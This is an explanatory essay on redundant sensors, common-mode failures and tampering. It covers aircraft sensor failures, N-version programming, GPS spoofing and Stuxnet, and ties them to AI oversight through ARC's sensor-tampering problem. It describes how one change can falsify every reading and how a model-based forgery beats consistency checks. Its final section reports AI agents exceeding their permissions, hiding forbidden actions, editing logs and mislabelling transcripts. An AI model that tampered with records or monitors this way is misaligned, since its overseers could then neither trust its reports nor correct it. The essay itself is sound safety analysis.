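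The third sensor was still working, and it set off the stall warning at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had moved the tail surface fully to its nose-up position. When the captain applied full thrust, the nose rose steeply and the crew lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning, and all seven people on board died. The improvised test and the trim also contributed to the accident, but a correct angle had been available throughout and the protection had not acted on it.

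A comparison went wrong in the same way in November 2014, when two of the three sensors on an Airbus A321, a longer aircraft of the same family, froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. An interim report by Germany's air-accident investigators, BFU (2015), includes Airbus's account of how the computers compare the sensors. They compare each angle with the average of all three and reject any unit whose angle differs from that average by more than a threshold. As long as units 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers use only those two in later calculations.

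When two of three sensors are stuck at the same value and the third is right, the correct reading is always twice as far from the average as either wrong one, as 26 was among the thermometers reading 20, 20 and 26. The correct reading therefore crosses the threshold first. On the A321, the computers rejected unit 3, which had the only working sensor.

Here the frozen sensors triggered the protection when it wasn't needed. The computers calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling and pushed its nose down, and it lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off. A fault message also pointed to the third sensor. Technicians on the ground suggested switching unit 3 off, which changed nothing. After looking at the readings from all three, they suspected that the first two were frozen and suggested switching off one of those. This disabled the protection, and the aircraft handled normally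 again. Airbus later told crews to switch off two of the three units if the same thing happened.

The algorithm that compares redundant sensors can also fail. *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, a notice from Australia's transport safety investigators (ATSB), describes a flaw in the flight computers of the larger Airbus A330 and A340. In one very specific situation, repeated spikes in the data from just one of three units could make the computers push the nose down. Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

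### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

The sensors blocked by ice were of the same kind and had been through the same rinse. Channels designed separately by different people might be less likely to fail together. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's reliability calculations assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

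*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set might have filtered out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

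Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 130 times if the failures had been independent. Three or more versions would have failed together less than once in the million cases, but they did so 704 times, including two cases in which eight versions failed.

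Separating the programmers by a continent did not prevent shared failures either. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and the same Irvine program failed with it each time. About a fifth of all failures occurred in a case where at least one other program also failed.

The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle they form and see whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but sometimes fails when a computer rounds. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately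 go wrong in the same places. They also raised the possibility that ordinary testing removes mistakes unique to one programmer and leaves the shared ones.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misdescribing its methods and findings. The original paper had already answered the natural objection that students wrote the programs. The participant with the most experience of real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, produced several faults also found in other versions. The size of the programs is a more serious limitation. The longest had 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson accept that their results apply only to small parts of a large system.

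They rejected the assumption of independent failures only for this one application, and did not claim that N-version programming fails or should be avoided. A system with more versions might still reach the required reliability if its designers allowed for shared failures in their calculations.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that developers of the most demanding systems cannot establish by testing that their particular programs fail independently. Confirming that three programs fail together only once in a billion runs would require observing billions of runs. They conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such reliabilities, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

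The question has become practical again. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, describes how language models have made programs so easy to produce that people are experimenting with many versions of one specification. If the same model writes all the versions, or models with similar tendencies do, they may vary less than the students' programs did.

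### When agreement is too good

Some early users of multiple versions of a program treated agreement between them as proof of correctness. Knight and Leveson describe two experiments in which the researchers assumed that an output was right whenever both programs produced it, so a shared mistake would have counted as a success. If versions can fail together, agreement may be weak evidence that an output is right, and it can even be evidence that the output is wrong.

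Return to the diamond. Suppose the odds that it is in the vault are even to begin with, and that each sensor is right 90% of the time, independently. If the diamond is gone, there is also a 1% chance that someone has tampered with every sensor to make it report "present". When *n* sensors all report "present", the odds that the diamond is there are

0.9ⁿ / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ)

The numerator is the chance that all *n* sensors correctly report a diamond that is there. The denominator is the chance that they all report a diamond that is missing, whether because of tampering or because every sensor happened to err.

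| Sensors that all report "present" | Odds if tampering is impossible | Odds with a 1% chance of total tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 66 to 1 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | 59 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ to 1 | 12 to 1 |

If every sensor reports the diamond, the odds that it is there peak at three sensors and then fall. With 44 sensors they are slightly worse than even, so perfect agreement is evidence that the diamond is gone. Untampered sensors with a 10% error rate seldom all agree, and ten of them would all report a real diamond only 35% of the time, whereas sensors that have all been tampered with agree every time.

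In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out this effect for several cases, including witnesses identifying a suspect in a police line-up. Using experimental data, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt begins to fall after three unanimous identifications, and it never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges found him guilty of a capital crime.

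How far confidence falls depends on how the hidden failure behaves. In the line-up, bias is equally likely for guilty and innocent suspects, so unanimity pushes the odds back towards even but not below. In the vault example, the odds can fall below even, because anyone has a reason to tamper only if the diamond is missing. Gunn and colleagues also consider a failure that makes a test much less accurate without making it useless. Confidence then rises, dips as the failure becomes likely, and rises again as the weak evidence accumulates.

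A little disagreement among sensors is reassuring only if a tamperer would have made them all agree. Under that assumption, if nine of the ten sensors in the vault example report "present" and one does not, the odds that the diamond is there are about 43 million to 1. But if the false readings include errors at the same rate as honest ones, no pattern of disagreement can distinguish a faked diamond from a real one, and the odds can never exceed 100 to 1, however many sensors there are.

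That ceiling is the inverse of the 1% chance of tampering. It matters more than the fall, because it remains even when the sensors are accurate enough that honest unanimity is normal and the fall disappears. Adding sensors doesn't change the ceiling, just as adding channels doesn't change the first term of the beta-factor formula. Gunn and colleagues give an extreme example from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 repetitions should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error in an ordinary computer may alter the program so that it accepts every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Error-correcting memory removes most of this risk, which further repetitions of the test can't reduce.

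### How far diversity helps

The usual remedy is diversity, which means measuring the same thing by different physical methods or with different designs. A scale under the diamond would keep working in a fog that blocked the cameras' view. In the model, diversity reduces β instead of adding channels. If it brought β down from 15% to 1%, three channels that each fail with probability 0.001 would all fail about once in 100,000 occasions instead of once in 6,700. This is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still about 10,000 times higher than it would be if the channels failed independently.

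Using different kinds of sensors removes only some shared causes of failure. The scale and the cameras may still depend on the same power supply or technician. Environmental causes are especially likely to spread across channels, so separating the channels physically can matter as much as varying their design. Hauge and colleagues suggest moving pressure transmitters off the same section of pipe and shielding detectors from sea spray, neither of which requires a new kind of sensor.

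The 27 programs suggest that having separate authors is not enough to keep software from failing together. Authors with different backgrounds and locations can still misunderstand geometry in the same way. Diverse specifications may not help much either if one person writes them all, as happened in an experiment Knight and Leveson mention that used specifications in three languages. They recommend the approach of hardware designers, who look for ways several components could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ. This approach is slower and can only address the shared causes that somebody thinks of.

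A system needs less from diversity when it has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. The designers only needed the two programs not to make the same mistake at the same time, and did not have to know which one was wrong. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so its computers must choose which readings to use.

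Flight 888T did have one diverse check that worked. Its computers estimated the aircraft's weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The frozen sensors made the first estimate wrong but did not affect the second. The estimates disagreed, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but none of the crew noticed it.

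## Single points through which every reading passes

The second weight estimate on flight 888T stayed correct because none of its data came from the frozen sensors. Engineers cannot determine the number of separate estimates in a system by counting its sensors, because several sensors may share an access point.

### From the scene to the reader

A reading goes through several stages before anyone uses it. The table follows the pictures from five cameras in the diamond's vault, all connected to one recorder, and gives an example of a single change at each stage.

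| Stage | Single change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Put a glass copy in the diamond's place | All five cameras correctly show something that looks like a diamond |
| Sensor | Tape a photo to one camera | One picture is false |
| Clock | Set the recorder's clock back an hour | All five pictures are genuine but carry the wrong time |
| Network | Replace the pictures where the cables meet | All five pictures are false from then on |
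| Stored data | Edit the recorder's files | All five pictures are false, including old ones |
| Reader | Alter the program that displays or scores the pictures | The files are correct, but the overseer sees something else |

Only the photo on the lens leaves four other cameras to contradict it, and even a single sensor may have one point inside it where someone could alter all its readings. *On the recognition of compromise in sensing systems* (Thornley, Damarla and colleagues, 2009) studies arrays of microphones that track vehicles by estimating the direction of a sound. If someone shuffles the microphones' connections, the array's own data stop making sense, which can expose the tampering. If someone rotates the stand that holds all the microphones, their data still agree, but the estimated direction is wrong and the vehicle's apparent route bends. The system needs information from outside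 the array to detect the rotation.

The clock is easy to overlook because no pictures pass through it. If it runs an hour slow, all five cameras that use it will record a three o'clock theft as happening at two, and that error may be enough to protect the thief. Otherwise unrelated organizations may also share a clock. In *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, Psiaki and Humphreys list mobile phone towers, power-grid monitors and automated stock trading among the systems that rely on satellite signals for precise time.

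Stored data, unlike readings at the earlier stages, can be faked after the event. A thief who wants to fool a camera must do it before the camera sees him, but someone who can edit the recorder can wait until after the theft, look at what each camera saw, and change only the pictures that need changing. A coding agent with write access to its own test logs can likewise wait for the results and change only the entries that need changing.

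### Counting changes instead of sensors

Safety engineers look for weak points like these with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) define a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of component failures that, if they all occur, will cause the event. "Smallest" means that the combination needs every one of its members. They write a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and", so that

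T = A + B·C

means that the event T occurs if A fails, or if B and C both fail. The minimal cut sets are A alone, and B with C. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes a cut set with one member as a single point of failure with no redundancy.

The same method works for tampering if deliberate changes replace failures. For example, the unwanted event could be that all five stored pictures show a diamond that is no longer there, with only the cameras and the recorder included in the tree.

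```
camera 1 ──┐
camera 2 ──┤
camera 3 ──┼──> recorder ──> overseer
camera 4 ──┤
camera 5 ──┘
```

If *R* stands for altering the recorder and *C*₁ to *C*₅ for altering each camera, then

T = R + C₁·C₂·C₃·C₄·C₅

There are two minimal cut sets, one with five members and one with a single member, so falsifying every reading can take one change instead of five. Under the rule for consistency checks, this would still count as five false readings, because the count is based on how many channels are wrong, not on how much work it took to make them wrong.

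One change can take more work than several. Suppose that altering a camera takes a day and altering the recorder takes three. With two cameras, the thief would do better to alter both, but with five he would do better to alter the recorder, which would still take three days if there were fifty cameras. Cameras beyond the third therefore add no work for the thief.

Vesely and colleagues point out that engineers can draw several correct fault trees for one system, all with the same minimal cut sets. But a tree contains only the components that somebody thought to include. If the engineer leaves out the administrator who can log in to the recorder, that administrator won't appear in any cut set.

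### One transmitter for every satellite

Satellite navigation has a consistency check of the kind described earlier, and researchers have defeated it at sea with one device. A GPS receiver estimates its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. The receiver's clock is not accurate enough for this, so every estimate contains the same unknown clock error and is called a pseudorange. The receiver needs four satellites to find its three coordinates and the clock error. With five or more, it can also check whether the pseudoranges are consistent with each other.

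This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes two main versions. One tests the residuals, and the other calculates the position from different subsets of the satellites and looks for the subsets that contain a fault. Both suit a system in which satellites develop faults one at a time. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) notes that the original RAIM was not designed for security.

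Suppose a receiver tracks seven satellites. By the rule from the power grids, an attacker who corrupted any four of them could shift the position without changing the residuals. Corrupting four satellites would be very hard, but one transmitter near the receiver can imitate all seven, because civil GPS signals are unencrypted and their format is public. The attacker chooses a false position and broadcasts the signals that a receiver there would pick up, which is the undetectable falsification a = Hc applied to radio signals. *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, by Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues, explains how the false signals begin in step with the true ones, overpower them, and then move away from them together, so that the residuals stay small throughout.

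Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, report a June 2013 test of false GPS signals on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. According to UT Austin, their university, the researchers aimed a transmitter about the size of a briefcase at the ship's two GPS antennas from an upper deck. The captain was steering to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of a planned line.

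The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as an ocean current might. The captain corrected for the drift, which took the yacht off its line in the opposite direction. Once it was 200 metres off, which takes about seven minutes at that speed, the researchers raised the drift to 2 metres per second. They stopped at 700 metres, and the yacht continued on a parallel track without any alarm having sounded on the bridge.

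The ship's spare GPS equipment was no help. Spare units became standard partly because of a 1995 accident, in which the antenna cable of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off its route before running aground near Nantucket. A second unit protects against a loose cable but not against false signals, which reach both units. Many other instruments on a modern bridge also take their position from GPS, including the electronic chart and the system ships use to report their positions to one another, so an officer could check several screens and see the same false position on each.

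A ship has instruments that depend little or not at all on satellites, such as a gyrocompass and a log that measures speed through the water. Bhatti and Humphreys built a detector that compares them with GPS, and later ran it on the data from the yacht. The log was broken, so they assumed a steady 15 knots. The detector missed the slow stage, but in four of the five timings they tried, it caught the fast stage before the ship was 700 metres off.

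The slow attack succeeded because navigators estimate the current from the difference between GPS and the ship's independent instruments, so a false GPS position that drifts slowly enough looks like the effect of a current. Bhatti and Humphreys calculate that the worst attack would carry a ship past a 200-metre limit undetected about 90% of the time. In a scenario with slower attacks, they find that the risk is close to zero for limits of 7 kilometres or more. The independent instruments could not keep the yacht in its corridor, but they do limit how far an attacker can take a ship.

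Psiaki and colleagues tried a less subtle attack on the same yacht. In 50 minutes, false signals moved its reported position from the Adriatic to the coast of Libya, at more than 900 knots in mid-course and up to 23 kilometres underground. Nobody on the bridge could have believed this, but RAIM checks only whether the pseudoranges fit some position, and a position inside the Earth fits as well as any other.

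Their own detector looks for the shared access point. Real satellites are scattered across the sky, whereas the false signals all come from one transmitter. The detector uses two antennas 14 centimetres apart and measures how each signal's phase differs between them. These differences vary with direction for real satellites but are identical for the false signals, and the detector can recognize the attack from this match within a fraction of a second.

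An attacker could respond by aiming a separate transmitter at each antenna. Psiaki and Humphreys think this would be practical only with a cooperative victim, such as a fishing crew that deceives its own tracker to poach. An AI system in charge of its own sensors would have the same kind of access as that crew. Encryption is also an incomplete defense, because an attacker who cannot generate an encrypted signal can still record one and rebroadcast it.

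When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote, nobody had confirmed a malicious attack of this kind. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites a working group's estimate that false signals affected 41,000 flights in one month. Boeing now collects reports of interference from aircraft in service (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, 2026). But America's aviation regulator had not finished assessing the risks and could not monitor all such threats in real time, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

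### Twenty-one seconds of normal readings

The yacht's receivers correctly measured false signals. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, instead falsified the readings after they reached the plant's controllers. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how it did this from its code and from pictures of the plant.

An early version of Stuxnet tried to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them. One industrial controller handled the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges, and the malware placed itself between the sensors and the controller's normal program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The operators' screens and the automatic alarms both received the loop. The normal program kept running on false readings, but its commands no longer had any effect.

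More pressure sensors on the same controller would only have given the malware more values to record. The plant also had smaller, separate controllers that opened exhaust valves when the pressure rose. The attackers had to deceive these too, and Langner believes they did it over a data link from the main controller. If he is right, the same change could reach a safeguard that looked separate.

Langner says that the better-known later version, which changed the speed of the rotors, did not replay recorded values, contrary to many accounts. That version suspended the controller's normal program, which updated the speeds in the controller's memory. Any display that read that memory would have kept showing the last normal speed. Since the rotors normally spin at a constant speed, a frozen number would have looked right, so the attackers had no need to forge one.

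The sound of the rotors did not pass through the controller. The attack slowed at least 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped them up again. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard these changes if they had taken off their protective headsets. Outsiders do not know how many controllers the malware infected or how much damage it did, so the code is good evidence of how the attackers meant to deceive the operators but weaker evidence of how well they succeeded.

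### The dataset and the scene

If a training process later uses a reading, the reading's path continues beyond the screen. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a proposal to deploy many redundant sensors and study how each could fail. ARC's first worry is about what counts as a reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in some datacentre, an AI system that seized control of the datacentre could write any readings it chose and erase the evidence from every sensor upstream.

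This distinction matters because the predictor in the vault example learns from stored readings. As long as nobody has edited the files, they contain exactly what the camera captured, so the training data cannot show which of the two the predictor has learned to predict. The two differ only when a plan edits the files, and a predictor of file contents will then predict a perfect picture of a diamond. ARC expects even deeper ambiguities in practice, and would prefer a method that does not depend on how the predictor resolves them.

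ARC sees some promise in making sensors harder to corrupt. Developers could use other AI systems to help build and attack the sensors. The overseer would only need to judge whether a particular record might be the result of tampering, which doesn't require a sensor that reliably detects a takeover. It could also reject any record that was odd when it didn't have to be. But ARC is frightened by the prospect of a world in which the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power prevents it. In fault-tree terms, safety would then depend on every cut set remaining too difficult to bring about, however capable the systems became.

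A thief who changes the scene has no use for control of the dataset. If all five cameras look into the vault through one window, a screen in the window that shows a film of the diamond deceives all of them. Cameras on different walls are harder to fool this way, because a flat screen would have to show each camera its own view. A solid glass copy of the diamond avoids that problem because it looks right from every side. Even if the cameras, clocks and files are all in perfect order, adding fifty more cameras would show the same copy.

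Adding other kinds of instruments makes the thief's job harder, because each new kind of measurement tests another property that the copy must have. Another camera only shows the copy's appearance from another angle.

### Separating the paths

Suppose the owner of the vault buys another recorder, and connects cameras 1 to 3 to recorder *A* and cameras 4 and 5 to recorder *B*. The thief must now make both groups show the diamond:

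T = (A + C₁·C₂·C₃) · (B + C₄·C₅)

Multiplying this out gives four minimal cut sets. At one day for each camera and three for each recorder, they cost as follows:

| Changes | Days |
|---|---|
| Both recorders | 6 |
| Recorder A, cameras 4 and 5 | 5 |
| Recorder B, cameras 1 to 3 | 6 |
| All five cameras | 5 |

The fastest way to fake every reading now takes five days instead of three, with the same number of cameras. But if one password opens both recorders, and a thief can steal and use it in four days, the time falls to four days. Separate administrators with separate passwords would bring it back to five, unless both recorders install updates from the same supplier.

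Other kinds of separation help in different ways. Separate power supplies mainly prevent a thief from passing off missing pictures as a breakdown, since a power cut blanks a camera but does not make it show a diamond. Separate clocks expose a change to one of them, unless both set themselves by GPS. Separate storage protects old readings if they were copied before the thief reached the original, but a backup that runs at midnight will also copy a forgery made at eleven.

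Separating the equipment still leaves every sensor observing the same scene. The owner also has to bring the readings together eventually, because a consistency check compares them. Several people could each run the comparison on their own machine, so that a thief would have to deceive all of them. A training process has less room for this because it eventually needs one score for each attempt.

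## What is needed to fake every reading consistently

Suppose the vault's owner has separated the paths as far as possible, so that each of 20 sensors has its own clock, cable and recorder. A thief who takes the diamond must falsify 20 records so that they all show the same undisturbed vault. Whether a capable thief could do this depends on how quickly the work grows as the owner adds sensors.

### Why more sensors seem to make faking harder

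The number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of sensors. With *n* channels there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 channels give 10 pairs and 20 channels give 190. An overseer can also compare larger groups. When someone altered only the first of the three tank gauges, the readings were 13, 4 and 6. Any two of these could be true together, so the overseer can find the contradiction only by comparing all three. With 20 channels, there are 1,048,555 groups of two or more to compare.

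The faked readings also need realistic noise. Untampered thermometers should disagree slightly, and for three of them the chi-squared score falls below 0.02 only one time in a hundred. If a thief sets all three to exactly 20 degrees, hour after hour, a test for unusually small residuals will detect the tampering, even though a test for large ones won't.

Timing is another difficulty, because a camera, a microphone and a vibration sensor should all register the vault door closing at the right moments. *LandV* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how clearly bad timing shows in recordings from self-driving cars. It compared distances estimated from camera pictures with distances from lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses, and counted two distances as agreeing if they differed by less than 25%. In genuine recordings, about 80% of the distances agreed across whole scenes, and 72% on individual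 objects. Pairing each lidar scan with a picture from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds earlier or later reduced agreement to 67% across scenes and 51% on objects.

The thief also has to know which channels exist, because one forgotten camera can expose the forgery even if the other 19 records are faked perfectly. Failed attempts may trigger alarms or leave half-edited files, which an investigator can find even if a later attempt succeeds. ARC calls it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace.

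### One fictitious world

Faking every reading consistently takes less work than the number of comparisons suggests, because most comparisons follow from others. If the first thermometer matches the second and the second matches the third, the first must match the third. In the linear model, leaving noise aside, the comparisons reduce to *m* − *n* independent equations. Twenty thermometers in one room form 190 pairs but only 19 independent equations, and the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus power grid form 628,881 pairs but only 823.

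A faker can choose a false state of the world and work out what each sensor would read in it, instead of solving those equations one at a time. The false readings then agree because they all come from the same state, as true readings do. Falsifications of the form a = Hc work this way, and an attacker who adds one to the true readings also keeps the real sensor noise.

ARC describes accurate readings in the vault as consistent because the world is consistent, whereas someone has to design convincing false readings to agree with each other. Similarly, an artist who paints 20 views of a room by hand has to check that the lamp casts the same shadow in each. If she builds the room in a 3D modelling program instead, the shadows match without checking, however many views she produces.

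A rough formula for the cost of such a forgery is

M + n(A + Ud)

where *M* is the cost of building the model, *A* is the cost of gaining write access to one channel, *U* is the daily cost of keeping up one channel's false readings, and *d* is the number of days. The cost rises in proportion to the number of channels, and the number of pairs does not appear. If the channels share a recorder, the thief may have to pay *A* only once.

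If the thief is the AI that runs the vault, the work measured by *M* may already be done. Forging readings requires something much like the predictor of camera pictures the AI already has, so the component that makes the AI useful also makes it a better forger.

An experiment with the pedestrian counters in Melbourne suggests that false readings take longer to detect when they come from a common source. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues falsified the counts from five counters and measured how long each detector took to flag them. The best rival to their own system took a median of 17 hours when the false counts were replays of old ones, 14 hours when they were the true counts reduced by a fifth, and 93 hours when they all came from one invented pattern of foot traffic. When the researchers tuned attacks against each detector individually, none of the rivals detected them in the median run.

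### How accurate the model has to be

Anyone faking sensor readings works from an imperfect model of the system. The survey *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016) quotes Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad's argument that attackers on a power grid do not know in real time which circuit breakers are open or how the transformers are set.

If the grid's table is H but the attacker believes it is H + ΔH, the falsification becomes (H + ΔH)c. The Hc part leaves the residual unchanged, but the ΔHc part generally does not. Because ΔHc is proportional to both the error ΔH and the lie c, doubling the error halves the size of the lie the attacker can tell at the same risk of an alarm.

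In *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) simulated an attacker who knew the layout of a 14-bus grid but had inaccurate values for the electrical properties of its lines. To hide a false reading on one particular meter, the attacker had to manipulate 11 measurements, falsifying some and blocking others. With a perfect model of the grid, the attack would have set off the alarm no more often than the normal 5% false-alarm rate. Detection became more likely as the errors in the line values grew from 10% to 20% and 30%.

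An accurate model helped this attacker more than access to every measurement. At the same risk of detection, an attacker with a perfect model who could falsify only 10 of the 11 measurements distorted the estimates of electricity demand more than one who could falsify all 11 but whose model had errors of up to 20%. Pan and colleagues therefore advise operators to protect their model of the grid, and suggest that operators could also mislead attackers with a fake one.

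Keeping the model secret helps less if attackers can learn it from data. Higgins, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information*, describe an attacker who starts with no information about a grid and learns its layout and properties from records of power flows. But *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker who starts without a model needs informative data, and that getting it conflicts with staying unnoticed. A system that barely changes reveals little about how it would respond to a change, so the attacker may have to disturb it.

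Recordings of normal operation were enough to fake readings in two recent tests on vehicles. The first, reported in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), used a simulated car that steers itself to stay in its lane. The attacker had no model of the car or its detectors, and falsified only the car's reported distance from the centre of the lane. The car moved up to 1.25 metres off course and spent 9.2 of the attack's 9.6 seconds outside its lane, which it left once it was 0.9 metres off course. Seven monitors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time, compared with 66% to 100% of the time under conventional attacks.

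The second test, in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026), used a generative model trained only on normal recordings. The attack pushed a simulated car 2.51 metres out of its lane. In a real-time test with truck hardware, it caused a speed error of about 8 km/h and stayed below the detection threshold.

These attackers had an easier task than the thief in the vault. In the lane-keeping test, the attacker left the other channels alone, and those channels were tied to the car's position too loosely to reveal a small, steady error. Both attacks also assumed unrestricted write access, long recordings and driving conditions like those in the recordings. An operator could detect tampering more reliably by counting alarms over a longer period, but the car left its lane within seconds. In 1,000 independent checks,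 an untampered system would raise about 10 false alarms, and an attack with a 2.4% alarm rate would raise about 24.

### Generated camera and lidar data

Nobody can write down the table *H* for a street or a room full of cameras. Generative models can learn a substitute from recordings, and self-driving car companies already use these models to generate training and test data. The data are useful only if the different sensors appear to show the same scene.

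*Genesis* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates multi-camera video and lidar data together, using one shared description of the scene. *LiFi* (2026) generates lidar data to match real camera pictures, as a forger would have to do if he could alter the lidar but not the cameras. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the self-driving company Waymo, turns video from a single dashboard camera into eight matching camera views and lidar data.

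The LandV paper measures how well generated camera and lidar data match, comparing LandV with UniScene, an older system that generates both from a shared 3D map of which spaces are occupied. The table gives the share of distances on which camera and lidar agreed, under the same 25% rule as before.

| Camera and lidar data | Whole scenes | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 80.4% | 72.2% |
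| LandV | 75.7% | 70.2% |
| Real recordings, mistimed by 0.4–1.1 seconds | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| UniScene with the true 3D map | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| UniScene | 61.2% | 54.9% |

By this measure, LandV's invented scenes are more consistent than real recordings that are about a second out of sync. But UniScene's results show that a common world is not enough. Even when the researchers gave it the true map, agreement across whole scenes rose by less than three percentage points. The faker also needs an accurate model of how each sensor would record that world. In LandV, the parts that generate video and lidar exchange information as they work.

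Feng and colleagues also gave an AI model 150 pairs of pictures that were supposed to show the same object, from different cameras or at different times, and had it judge whether they matched. Real pairs passed 97% of the time and LandV's passed 78%. Most of LandV's failures involved objects that the judge could not recognize. It accepted 117 of the 119 pairs in which it recognized both objects.

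An overseer could detect a gap of this size by making enough comparisons. In 100 pairs, real footage would produce about 3 failures and LandV's footage about 22. With hours of footage, the overseer could detect a much smaller gap. But nobody designed LandV to fool a detector. A forger with a good copy of the overseer's test could generate many versions of a scene and keep the most convincing one.

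Length is a bigger problem for the forger. LandV generates 16 frames at a time, which is just over one second. Wang and colleagues make longer sequences by using each generated moment as the starting point for the next. They note that errors accumulate over long sequences, and they reduce this by training the model on its own imperfect output. The clips in their paired test set last three seconds. A thief who wants the vault to look undisturbed for a year needs a sequence about ten million times as long.

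A quiet vault is far easier to fake than a busy street, though. Stuxnet could loop 21 seconds of recorded values because the enrichment plant's normal readings hardly changed. Readings recorded together in the real vault agree with one another, so the thief may be able to replay them without a generative model until something unexpected happens. If a visitor switches on a torch, the thief has to fake the light from each camera's angle and the visitor's effect on the thermometers and microphones.

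### What AI agents have concealed

Some early evidence about AI agents comes from staged tasks, including those that *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) adapted from work by Denison and colleagues from the same year. In several of these tasks, a model can run commands on a computer and is told that neither the user nor the model that scores it can see those commands. This makes concealment easy, because the record of the commands is already hidden and the model only has to give a misleading answer.

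By 2026, developers had recorded agents falsifying more than one record of the same event. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes early versions of the model taking forbidden actions and trying to hide them, including from a log of file changes. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports another case, in which the model gave itself permission to edit something that was off limits, then removed the evidence and described the removal as innocent tidying. The cleaned-up file and the explanation were both misleading, and they were consistent with each other.

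Such cases occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card. Anthropic says that active obfuscation occurred "in rare cases" with previous versions of the model. In separate simulations of high-stakes work, Anthropic found agents that secretly changed code and agents that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next.

A broader collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by the AI evaluation organization METR, listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded the limits of its task and behaved deceptively, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

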